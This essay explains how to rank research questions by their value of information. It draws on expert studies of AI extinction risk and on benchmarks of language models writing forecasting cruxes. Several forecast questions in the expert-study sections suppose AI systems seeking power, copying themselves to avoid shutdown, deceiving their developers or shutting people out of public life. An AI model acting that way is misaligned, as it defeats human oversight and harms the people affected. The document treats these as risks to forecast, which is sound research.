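The expectation that later researchers will make today's work worthless could well be wrong for any particular question. Their help may come too late or go to companies that don't share it, or they may be good at engineering but poor at philosophy. If there is an even chance that they will make today's work on a question worthless, the expected value of that work falls by half. A question that was three times as valuable as the alternative would still be the better choice. At a 90 percent chance, the value falls to a tenth, and few questions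 would still be the better choice.

The argument also concerns questions that people answer mainly by thinking. A researcher who needs data may not be able to postpone collecting it. If she wants to know how firms decided in 2026 whether to hand work over to AI, she should interview their managers while they still remember. Postponing also can't improve a forecast about 2030 if the help arrives in 2031.

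The essay also raises a doubt about reasoning back from the very late stages of the AI transition to what people should do now, because that reasoning has to pass through several eras that nobody can picture well. The same doubt applies to some ultimate questions. If a researcher's chain of sub-questions runs through a world she can't describe, she will have trouble saying how much any answer should change her view, and without that she can't rank the sub-questions by VOI.

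### Writing down the update in advance

The researcher asks the platform first, since that has the higher value per week. While she waits for a reply, she turns to the failed projects. Before looking at any of them, she writes down the date, her current estimate of 20 percent, and that she will move to 26 percent if the result points to a yes or 14 percent if it points to a no.

These planned updates have to average out to her current forecast. Suppose there are 1,000 futures that fit everything she knows today, and in 200 of them AI is doing more than half of paid remote work by the end of 2030. The study points to a yes in 500 futures, including 130 of the 200, and to a no in the other 500, including the remaining 70. The outcome therefore occurs in 26 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second. These average to 20 percent, her current forecast, because sorting the futures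 into two groups doesn't change how many of them have the outcome.

If she planned to go up to 26 percent after a yes and stay at 20 after a no, she would therefore repeat the mistake she nearly made with sub-question B. The two movements needn't be the same size. The platform's answer could raise her forecast by 12 points or lower it by 3, and these balance because she thinks the drop is four times as likely as the rise.

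Suppose the study points to a yes, but she only wants to go up to 21 percent. She should look for something she has learned that wasn't in the plan. Perhaps she sorted some of the projects twice and often put them in different groups, so that the study now seems right only three times in five. The correct forecast would then be 22 percent, and she should write down why. But if 26 just feels too high to her, she has no new reason to doubt a figure she accepted a month ago. She should either move to 26 or admit that she never believed A mattered as much as she claimed. If she never believed it, her estimate of A's VOI was too high, and her estimates for similar questions may have been too high as well.

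After ten or twenty such entries, she can check for drift. If her forecast has gone up almost every time, by similar amounts, she has probably been changing it too little each time, since she could have predicted the next rise from the previous ones. A few rises in a row could easily be chance.

Once she has moved to 26 percent, she has to rank the remaining questions again. A is now worth 0.028 bits, down from 0.047, because she already has part of the answer. The platform's data, if they ever come, are worth slightly more, 0.018 bits instead of 0.015. A yes from those data would now take her to 40 percent and a no to 22, assuming that the two kinds of evidence have nothing else in common. Her old plan of 32 and 17 percent would have left her forecast too low either way, because those figures don't account for the study's result.

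### When to stop

Medical researchers have a standard rule for deciding whether to do more research. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* explains that more research is worthwhile if its expected value is greater than its financial cost plus what is lost by delaying the decision. The researcher can use a version of this rule by setting a minimum value per week, below which she would rather work on something else. She should set it before she starts, because otherwise she may be tempted to stop as soon as her forecast reaches a number she likes.

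Someone with a choice to make can use a simpler test for when to stop investigating. Her brother can stop when no result he could get before March would change what he does, even if he is still very uncertain.

The value of a perfect answer gives a quick way to reject studies. The full answer to A was worth $1,000 to him, so he shouldn't pay more than that for any prediction of it, however accurate. A study that costs less may still not be worth buying. *Value of information*, an analysis carried out partway through a trial of a treatment for elderly patients, warns that a perfect answer sets only an upper limit and that real data are most likely worth far less. A $500 study of the failed projects would pass this test, but he shouldn't buy it because it is worth only $200.

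Before stopping, the researcher should check her remaining questions in pairs, since two answers can be valuable together even when neither is worth much alone. She should also stop, or at least go back to her list of grounds, if several results in a row have changed her forecast much less than she planned. Either the forecast depends on something she hasn't written down, or she is refusing to change her mind, and another study won't fix either problem.

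### Choosing what is easy to measure

One objection is that this approach leads researchers to study what they can measure and neglect what matters. Tetlock's critics made a similar complaint about forecasting tournaments, citing the drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp-post because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that this happens in science. In its experiment, groups of players chose among five projects of unknown value, saw what everyone's choices had paid, and then chose again. When the researchers revealed a project of middling value at the start, groups became 56 percent less likely to find the best one. Revealing a bad project had no significant effect, and revealing the best one helped.

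They then looked at research on the genes behind 3,864 diseases. When scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, they were 16 percentage points less likely to make a major breakthrough afterwards than when all the early candidates had been poor. This can happen even when everyone chooses sensibly, because a player who tries an unknown project bears the risk alone, while everyone can use what she finds. Each player therefore does better by taking the safe option and hoping that somebody else will explore.

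The method partly guards against choosing questions just because they are easy to measure. A question that anyone can settle in an afternoon has a VOI of zero if the answer wouldn't change the forecast. The researcher's ranking led her away from the Remote Labor Index, the part of her problem that was easiest to measure, and towards the platform's data on what clients buy. But the ranking covers only the questions on her list, and dividing by weeks of work moves the difficult ones down. Her hunch that AI will be slow to learn work that depends on clients has played little part in the ranking, although it is one of the main reasons her forecast is 20 percent rather than 60.

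A better reply is that making something measurable is also an investigation, and she can value it like any other. She could write ten small jobs in which the client changes the brief halfway through, hire freelancers to do them, and give the same jobs to an AI agent. The first run would be crude, and she might need several weeks to learn as much as the platform could tell her in one email. But she or anyone else could then repeat the test on every new model at little cost. Most of the benefit would go to other people, so she might never build the test if she counted only the bits she expects to gain herself. A funder who cares about the whole field has more reason to pay for it than she has to build it unpaid.

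## Tests with experts: which questions would change forecasts of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has taken real people through much the same steps as the remote-work researcher, with the harder ultimate question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The institute's conditional-trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, defined "extinction" as a world population below 5,000, with AI as an immediate cause. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviewing experts about what would change their minds produces better questions than those already popular on forecasting websites.

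### From an interview to a scored question

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts, most of whom had worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. Each person first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer usually asked next for an event that could happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. Interviewees had to think the event was at least 10 percent likely, to exclude alarming events that almost certainly won't happen. Interviewees brainstormed, picked their best candidate, and said what their probability of extinction would be if it happened. Then they did the same for later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

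The 10 percent rule only partly worked. Interviewers noticed that people still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events. They also regretted not asking how likely each event was, since the answers would have shown who had followed the rule.

A separate team turned the experts' ideas into 75 forecasting questions. One expert had imagined AI effectively blacklisting many people from some important part of life, followed by a weak response. The team's question can resolve yes by 2030 in any of five ways. For example, it would resolve yes if AI systems stopped at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens in a democracy from taking part in a national election, or stopped more than 3 percent of a country's residents from travelling for three months. People could agree on whether these things had happened, but the team left out the weak response, which was part of what worried the expert.

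Eight superforecasters then scored the questions. They first spent about a minute on each one, and the institute used these quick judgements to help choose a shortlist. They then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating the chance of a yes and how likely they would think extinction was after a yes. The institute calculated the forecast after a no from those numbers, as the remote-work researcher did for sub-question B. It reported each score as a percentage of maximum VOI, the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove.

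### Interview questions against popular ones

For comparison, the superforecasters also scored ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting websites. McCaslin and colleagues chose these mainly because many people had forecast on them. Nine of the 13 interview questions that got full scores beat all ten popular questions. Answering the best interview question would remove 6.34 percent of the average superforecaster's uncertainty, compared with 0.28 percent for the best popular question. That popular question was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of making superintelligent AI safe.

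Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025; chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but the scores varied so much that this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

The popular questions were easy to beat, because people forecast on them out of interest. "Will a language model beat a chess grandmaster?", which scored 0.00 percent, was not written to learn about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the popular questions were easy to beat, but say the result is still useful to anyone who hopes to base plans on forecasts.

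The shortlist gave the interview questions a further advantage. Most of the 13 were chosen because they had scored well in the quick round, either with these same superforecasters or with people standing in for experts. The institute picked only two at random from the bottom half, and these scored 0.26 and 0.02 percent, no better than the popular questions. The study is therefore evidence for interviewing people and then filtering what they suggest, but it doesn't show that a typical interview question beats a typical website question. A fairer test would filter both sets in the same way. The institute had collected 265 website questions, and the most informative of them may not be the most popular.

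The interviews did cover subjects that the websites had neglected. Fifteen of the 21 experts named a warning sign connected with *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. A member of the research team compared 31 of the interviewees' ideas on this subject with the website questions and found that existing questions mostly or wholly covered only two. The comparison was one person's judgement, but it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of a tiny probability.

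### How much depends on one forecaster

The question about AI locking people out of ordinary life came second, removing an average of 3.55 percent of the forecasters' uncertainty. Nearly all of that average came from one superforecaster, who put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent and the chance of the lockout at 0.5 percent, but would raise the extinction forecast to 10 percent if the lockout happened. By the consistency condition, the forecast would fall to about 0.05 percent if it did not happen. The question would reduce this forecaster's entropy from 0.0114 bits to an expected 0.0085, removing a quarter of the uncertainty. For the other seven forecasters, it removed about half a percent on average.

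The view is coherent, and it implies that half of the extinction risk comes from futures in which the lockout happens first. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers in their averages because an odd opinion among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. But the score is very sensitive to the probability of the lockout, which hardly anyone could estimate well. If the forecaster had thought the lockout 0.25 percent likely instead of 0.5 percent, the question would have removed 12 percent of the uncertainty instead of 25 percent.

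Two months earlier, in the quick round, the same person had given answers worth only 1.8 percent for this question. Across the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' quick scores were almost uncorrelated with their later ones (0.03). Everyone who scored the question about revenue from deep learning in the quick round gave answers that made it worthless, yet it finished second among the 2030 questions. Some of these changes may reflect longer thought or altered wording. Still, a researcher who ranks her own questions in an afternoon should probably rank them again a few weeks later before she spends months on the top one.

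The top question's rank also depended mostly on one person's opinion. The question asks whether, by 2050, AI will kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and experts will then judge that the world's response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. Without this question, the later interview questions would have been less than five times as informative as the popular ones, instead of eleven times. A safer choice is the question of whether developers will have to shut down an expensive AI system because it has tried to gain power, for example by hoarding resources or infiltrating important systems. It averaged only 1.59 percent, but when the institute repeatedly resampled its forecasters to see how the ranking changed, this question beat the other later ones 87 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the top question. None of the differences between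 individual questions was statistically significant.

Some people think a single probability is the wrong way to express a belief about AI risk. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* compares the problem to a die on which one side is known to have a star and three others might have one. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere from one in six to four in six, and a single figure doesn't show how much of that is ignorance. One of the interviewees took a similar view and would only say that the risk of extinction was between 0.1 and 50 percent. A range like that doesn't give a single VOI, but a researcher can calculate the VOI at both ends and see whether her ranking of the questions changes.

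### What moved experts and what moved superforecasters

Eleven experts also scored questions. They had less time, so each saw a random selection, and only four to six experts scored any one question. On average they put the risk of extinction at 16.8 percent, while the superforecasters put it at 0.25 percent. The table gives the average share of uncertainty that each group expected an answer to remove.

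| Event, and the year by which it would happen | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
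| Experts expect pathogens that could cause extinction to become feasible and cheap (2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks hard, and politicians pay little attention (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches graduate students in a broad exam (2040, from a website) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. Experts learned something from these questions too, but much more from questions about alignment and about how capable AI would become. Since all the superforecasters were sceptical about the risk and nearly all the experts were worried, the study can't show whether this difference comes from their training or from the views they started with.

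The superforecasters interpreted the experts' top question differently, and on average thought that a yes would slightly lower the risk. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters pictured a world in 2070 with no highly capable AI, rather than one where such AI exists and isn't aligned. The risk of extinction is very different in these two worlds, but the answer to the question is yes in both. It would be better to ask first whether highly capable AI exists, and then whether any of it is aligned.

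The later questions removed an average of 5.9 percent of the experts' uncertainty, compared with 0.63 percent for those due by 2030 (p = .043). This is a problem for working back from a distant forecast, because the questions that mattered most to the experts would also take the longest to answer. The superforecasters' averages were much closer, at 1.5 and 1.2 percent.

The experts' best near-term questions may be among those the institute never showed them. To choose the shortlist, five colleagues who knew the experts' views well predicted which questions the experts would value. For 2030, their predictions had a strong negative correlation with the experts' scores. One of the two questions picked at random from the bottom half, about AI buying goods and services on its own, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. A researcher who relies on an expert's judgement should ask that expert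 directly what would change their mind, because even close colleagues may guess wrong.

It can also be hard to tell which way an event would move a forecast. On average, the experts thought the lockout would nearly double the risk of extinction. A reader of the study asked why, since a frightening incident could push governments and companies into making AI safer. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those who did might not expect this kind of incident to prompt a useful reaction. In another of the institute's studies, worried participants said that a series of escalating, deadly *warning shots* (incidents that alert people to a danger before a greater disaster) would lower their estimate of the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

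The dropped condition may matter here. The expert who thought of the lockout had also specified an inadequate response to it, so both parts of the original event were bad news. In the finished version, forecasters had to guess how people would respond, so two forecasters who agreed about how dangerous AI is could still revise their forecasts in opposite directions.

### The value of discrimination

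An answer can be valuable to each of two people without bringing them any closer together. To measure whether it would, the institute uses the *value of discrimination*, or VOD, the amount by which an answer is expected to shrink a disagreement. Let a and b be two people's forecasts now, with a₁ and b₁ their forecasts after a yes and a₀ and b₀ after a no. If D is the distance between two forecasts and q is the chance of a yes, then

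VOD = D(a, b) − q·D(a₁, b₁) − (1 − q)·D(a₀, b₀)

The institute builds D from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but percentage points are easier to follow. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and a sceptic puts it at 1 percent, a gap of 19 points. They consider whether a safety test will find a dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030. The worried expert thinks a yes is 60 percent likely and would move to 26 percent after a yes or 11 percent after a no. The sceptic thinks a yes is 10 percent likely and would move to 7.3 percent after a yes or 0.3 percent after a no. The gap would therefore be 18.7 points after a yes and 10.7 points after a no.

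To average these, they need a single chance of a yes. The institute takes a compromise, the geometric mean of the two people's odds. The expert's odds are 1.5 to 1 and the sceptic's are 0.11 to 1. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives 0.41 to 1, or 29 percent. The expected gap is then

0.29 × 18.7 + 0.71 × 10.7 = 13 points

The answer should therefore close about 6 of the 19 points. A question with a positive VOD is a *convergent crux*. If the VOD is negative, the two people expect to disagree more after learning the answer, and the question is a *divergent crux*.

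The gap shrinks in this example only because the two people disagree about how likely a yes is. Suppose both think a yes is 30 percent likely, and the expert would move to 27 percent after a yes or 17 after a no, and the sceptic to 2.4 or 0.4. The gap would be 24.6 points after a yes and 16.6 after a no, which averages 19 points, the same as before. Each person's possible forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, have to average to their current forecast. When both use the same weights, the gap therefore has to average to the current gap. (This assumes that the expert stays above the sceptic whatever the answer. By the institute's own measure of distance, the expected gap can grow when the two agree on how likely a yes is, but it can't shrink.) People who want a question to settle an argument therefore need one whose answer they predict differently.

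### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to look for such questions. This is an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff of the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups read, made forecasts and talked online for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

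Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. The median forecast fell from 25 percent to 20 percent in the worried group and rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent among the sceptics. Some of this small convergence had little to do with argument. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

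One of the best near-term cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics were seldom persuaded by theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, while the worried participants would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts by just over 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

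This result is disappointing after eight weeks' work, but less surprising given how VOD is calculated. Rosenberg and colleagues recall that in the institute's earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the short term while disagreeing about extinction. When they agree on the chance of a near-term event, they can't expect that learning whether it happened will bring their forecasts of extinction closer. The Forecasting Research Institute also argues in its summary that if one question were likely to remove most of a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

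Near-term questions were more useful for understanding each side separately. At least half the participants in each group had a question whose answer would be worth at least 5 to 10 percent as much to them as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two people who each give an event a 20 percent chance. A worried participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent would lower it to 6.2 percent if the event happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't. A sceptic who starts at 1 percent would move to 3.37 percent if it happened and 0.41 percent if it didn't. These changes are substantial for each person, but the two groups usually wanted answers to different questions. The worried group cared most about alignment and alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.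 Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress are widely discussed but did not seem to be strong cruxes for either side.

The conditional-trees study found a similar difference, but it doesn't independently confirm the result. All eight of its superforecasters had already taken part in this collaboration, and the institute drew the study's experts from the list of candidates for the worried group.

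Another informative question for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among people the forecasters trust would mean that surprising new evidence had appeared. If so, the question has a high VOI but gives a researcher little to investigate, since it doesn't specify the evidence.

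### What explains the rest of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's own summary began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. But one reader of the institute's post noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left this claim out.

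Most of the disagreement seemed to concern the longer term. Both groups gave a probability of about 90 percent that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But for the year when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median estimate was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for even a very advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

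The groups came much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the population or a severe fall in human well-being. The worried group gave these a 40 percent chance and the sceptics 30 percent. Because the question changed both the period and the range of outcomes, it is unclear which change mattered more. But the answers suggest that many sceptics doubt that the disaster would be fast and final more than they doubt that AI is dangerous. Several sceptics said that even a 1 percent risk was far too high.

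Rosenberg and colleagues found more general differences in outlook behind these forecasts. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on most continents. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future. One reader suggested that this last difference might come from the subject rather than the people, since anyone predicting a break with all precedent has to explain why precedent won't hold. The institute would like to find out whether the same people differ in this way in other debates; if they don't, outlook would be a poor explanation.

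The conditional-trees study also suggests that the disagreement is deep. Seven of its superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four of their most informative questions: the lockout, the pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. If all four events happened, their average forecast of extinction would rise from 0.94 percent to about 10 percent, still lower than the experts' forecast of 16.8 percent before any of the events had happened.

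Other scholars who have worked with their opponents don't often report that someone simply changed their mind either. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, and 24 percent said that neither had. The other 41 percent or so gave more complicated answers, for example that the work had shown when each side's theory holds. The AI participants had a harder task, because they couldn't run an experiment on the question they disagreed about.

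### Whether people update as they predicted

All these scores depend on people's predictions of their own reactions. A superforecaster who says that a yes would triple her forecast is imagining how she would respond, perhaps decades from now, to an event described in a few sentences. Many found even the arithmetic difficult, and their first answers often implied that extinction following a particular event was more likely than extinction from AI in general. That is impossible, so the institute asked them to revise their answers.

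McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to the participants starting in 2030, when the earlier questions fall due, to see whether their new forecasts match their predictions. One question could allow a test before then. In its summarised form, the question is whether AI developers or experts will conclude, after a costly incident, that a leading company's AI behaved deceptively. Under the full wording, the answer is also yes if a leading company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems engaged in deceptive behaviour, even if no damage resulted. A company could publish such a report at any time.

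On average, the superforecasters thought this question 32 percent likely to resolve yes and expected a yes to roughly triple the risk of extinction. The experts thought it 66 percent likely and expected a yes to raise the risk by only about a tenth. If people update as they predict, a yes should change the superforecasters' forecasts a lot and the experts' hardly at all. But a superforecaster who had pictured a costly incident might reasonably barely update if the question resolved yes because of a paragraph in a company's safety report. The problem would then be the question's wording rather than her ability to predict her own reactions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the collaboration had a similar worry about its tests of AI abilities. The reader found some of the criteria confusing and thought one was much harder to meet than the others, since people would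 need a team of engineers to do it.

Forecasts also change for reasons unrelated to the chosen questions. Between July 2023 and the survey of combinations in early 2024, one superforecaster went from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and another from 1 to 4.2 percent, while the other five didn't change their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two were responding to events in those months, or to the exercise of thinking through the combinations. Both forecasts roughly quadrupled, more than the average change the superforecasters predicted for most single questions. If the institute compared a forecast from 2023 with one from 2030, it couldn't tell how much of the change came from any particular answer. It would do better to ask people shortly before and after an answer arrives.

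Even then, most of the answers may be no, and the small change that people predict after a no would be easy to miss among other changes in their forecasts. Questions that resolve quickly and often would make a better test. The institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where a forecaster can write down how she would update, see the answer the same day, and repeat the exercise dozens of times in a season.

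## Tests with language models: can they find the questions that matter

Researchers can ask language models for cruxes on hundreds of questions that resolve within months, which would be hard to do with experts. If people are betting on the ultimate question, researchers can also use the odds to see how beliefs changed when a crux was answered, rather than rely on anyone's guess about how the answer would change their mind.

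Dai and colleagues built CruxBench, published in September 2026, on this idea. They took their ultimate questions from Polymarket, a *prediction market* where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 24 cents suggests that traders think the event is about 24 percent likely. They kept 293 of more than 108,000 markets, after dropping those about sport, cryptocurrency or weather, those with little trading, and those whose answers were already nearly certain.

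For each ultimate question, Dai and colleagues picked a window of up to 30 days at random. They gave a model up to ten news articles from before the window and asked for one yes-or-no crux that would resolve within it. The models couldn't search the web, and every window began after their known training data ended, so that data couldn't include what happened. A separate AI system searched the news for how and when each crux resolved. People who checked a sample of its work agreed with it 92.6 percent of the time. The researchers then compared the ultimate question's average price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with its average price in the 24 hours after.

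### Estimating value when only one answer arrives

Dai and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the market moved after each crux was resolved, then average the results for all of a model's cruxes. They don't try to estimate the value of information (VOI) of a single crux, because only one of its two possible answers is ever observed.

The remote-work researcher's sub-question B shows why this works. A yes, which she thinks 2 percent likely, would take her forecast from 20 to 90 percent, a divergence of 1.653 bits. A no would take it to 18.6 percent, a divergence of only 0.0009 bits. If she watches B resolve, she will record one of those two figures, and neither is anywhere near B's VOI of 0.034 bits. But out of 1,000 questions like B, about 20 should resolve yes and 980 no, so the average is

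(20 × 1.653 + 980 × 0.0009) / 1,000 = 0.034 bits

The more likely answer turns up more often, so a simple average weights it correctly without anyone having to estimate the 2 percent.

The method needs market prices to be reasonable estimates of probability. It also needs the consistency condition to hold, so that the price after a crux resolves equals, on average, the price before. Dai and colleagues checked this condition on 2,088 cruxes, and it held to within a percentage point at every price level. There must also be enough separate questions for luck to even out, and the researchers mustn't leave out cruxes in a way that favours one answer. They scored any crux their system couldn't resolve as zero, so a model couldn't raise its score by being vague.

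The most doubtful assumption is that the crux caused the price to move. Other news arrives in the same 48 hours, and prices also fluctuate for no good reason. The divergence is never negative, so these unrelated movements don't cancel out. Dai and colleagues calculated that the average score for a randomly chosen hour was 0.007 bits, which is about what a useless crux would score if it resolved at a random moment.

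The method can also miss information, because traders often anticipate an answer. Nearly two thirds of the cruxes resolved no because the deadline passed without the event happening. By the last day, traders may already have made most of their adjustment for that answer.

### What the models scored

| Source of the crux | Estimated VOI (bits) | Cruxes that could be resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 95% |
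| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 89% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 94% |
| Random timing | 0.007 | – |
| Best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | – |

For a market that starts at 50 percent, 0.007 bits corresponds to a move of about 5 points, 0.016 bits to about 7.5 points, and 0.129 bits to about 21 points. A few large jumps account for much of each average. The typical movement was smaller, averaging 2.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes and 1.9 points for random timing.

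The hindsight figure comes from picking the moment in each window when the market moved most. No model could reach it, because some of the biggest jumps were surprises or noise. So we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.016 and 0.129 a better model could close.

Only the top three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and Dai and colleagues didn't correct for making eight comparisons. They also scored the models by how much the entropy fell, which should give the same VOI with enough data. Claude Opus 4.6 still came first, but GPT-5.4 fell from third to sixth, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no model significantly beat random timing. The order of the models is therefore uncertain, but better models do seem to write better cruxes. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with Epoch AI's index of general capability, which is based on more than 50 benchmarks, though this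 correlation rests on eight models.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes helped anyone forecast. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Three smaller models averaged 0.198 when they forecast the ultimate questions from the news articles alone, and 0.176 when they also had Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes and the answers to them.

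Part of that improvement may come from knowing anything at all about the following month. Cruxes from all eight models improved the Brier score, including those that had hardly beaten random timing. A useful comparison would have been to give the forecasters an unrelated headline from the same weeks and measure how much that helped.

A more direct check is whether the cruxes and the ultimate questions tended to resolve the same way. Across 2,152 cruxes, the answer was yes 32.4 percent of the time when the ultimate event happened and 29.5 percent when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. For the top three models, the difference was 11 or 12 percentage points. But this check probably makes the cruxes look worse than they were, because a yes can make the ultimate event less likely. For example, an arrest makes it more likely that stolen goods will turn up, while a suspect's escape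 abroad makes it less likely. If a model asks about both, the effects cancel out in the total.

### The Louvre jewels

In October 2025 thieves stole crown jewels from the Louvre, and traders bet on whether any of them would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would publicly identify or arrest a suspect by 15 November. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether they would both arrest and charge one. On 25 October the authorities announced two arrests, and the market price rose from about 24 to 43 percent, so Claude Opus 4.6's crux scored 0.135 bits. Formal charges followed four days later, when traders had little left to learn, so DeepSeek-V3.1's crux scored 0.002 bits.

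The arrest question is better for someone following the news, because it resolves as soon as there is something to learn. But if someone could have learned the answer to either question on 21 October, a yes to DeepSeek-V3.1's question would have been nearly as informative as a yes to the arrest question, because it would have implied an arrest. CruxBench measures what an answer adds when it becomes public. A researcher choosing what to investigate wants to know what the answer would add today, which can be much more if the news will come out gradually.

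When two models wrote closely similar cruxes for the same question and both included a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed 84 percent of the time. In about a quarter of closely similar pairs, the two cruxes resolved differently.

Weaker models don't always write the stricter question. Another market was on whether NewJeans, a pop group in a dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. The crux from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, was whether the members would engage in any public activity as NewJeans. It scored 0.502 bits when the group announced its return. The crux from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview required the announcement of a specific activity, such as a release or a live performance, and scored 0.0007. These individual scores are weak evidence about either model, for the same reason that one answer to B is weak evidence about B's VOI.

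### Predicting where forecasts will differ

A language model that forecasts the same event several times will often give different reasons and probabilities. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* whether a model can predict what those forecasts will disagree about. They call a sub-question a crux if the model's own forecasts disagree on it and its answer might have changed the conclusion.

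CruxBench defines a crux differently. It tests a crux against other people's beliefs about the world, while Reber and colleagues test it against the model's own reasoning, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose that every forecast of a basketball game assumes the star player is fit. His fitness is then not a crux for Reber and colleagues, because the forecasts agree about it, but it could be an excellent crux in CruxBench, because news of an injury would move the betting odds. Conversely, the forecasts might disagree about how well a team played last week. That could be a crux for Reber and colleagues, but it would be a poor one in CruxBench because traders already know the answer.

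Reber and colleagues collected two sets of forecasts before the events took place. For each of 15 events on Metaculus, including whether Frontier Airlines' parent company would file for bankruptcy, GPT-5-nano made about 30 forecasts, running new web searches every time. For each of 59 games in a college basketball tournament, GPT-5.4-nano made nine forecasts without new searches. Each team had three scouting reports, and each forecast used a different pairing of the two teams' reports.

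A model compared the nine forecasts two at a time, making 36 pairs, and listed the factual questions on which each pair differed. These were the actual cruxes. A model that hadn't seen the forecasts predicted what the cruxes would be. For each event or game, Reber and colleagues took 25 predicted cruxes and 25 actual ones, grouped those with the same meaning, and counted how many groups contained both kinds. They then shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random, without changing the groups, and counted again.

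In the basketball games, 13.4 percent of groups contained both kinds, compared with 39.2 percent after shuffling. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9 and 70.9 percent. The percentage was lower than after shuffling in nearly every individual game and event.

The shuffle shows how much two lists should overlap if they are random samples of the same cruxes, so this result doesn't mean that the model would have done better by guessing. Two lists with nothing in common would score zero. The predictions included some of the real disagreements, but the list as a whole was clearly different. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted a crux about whether free throws would be decisive. One thing the forecasts actually differed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

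Because that example suggested that the predictions were too vague to match, Reber and colleagues asked for more specific ones. Nearly all the new predictions included a figure, but the overlap stayed at about 17 percent.

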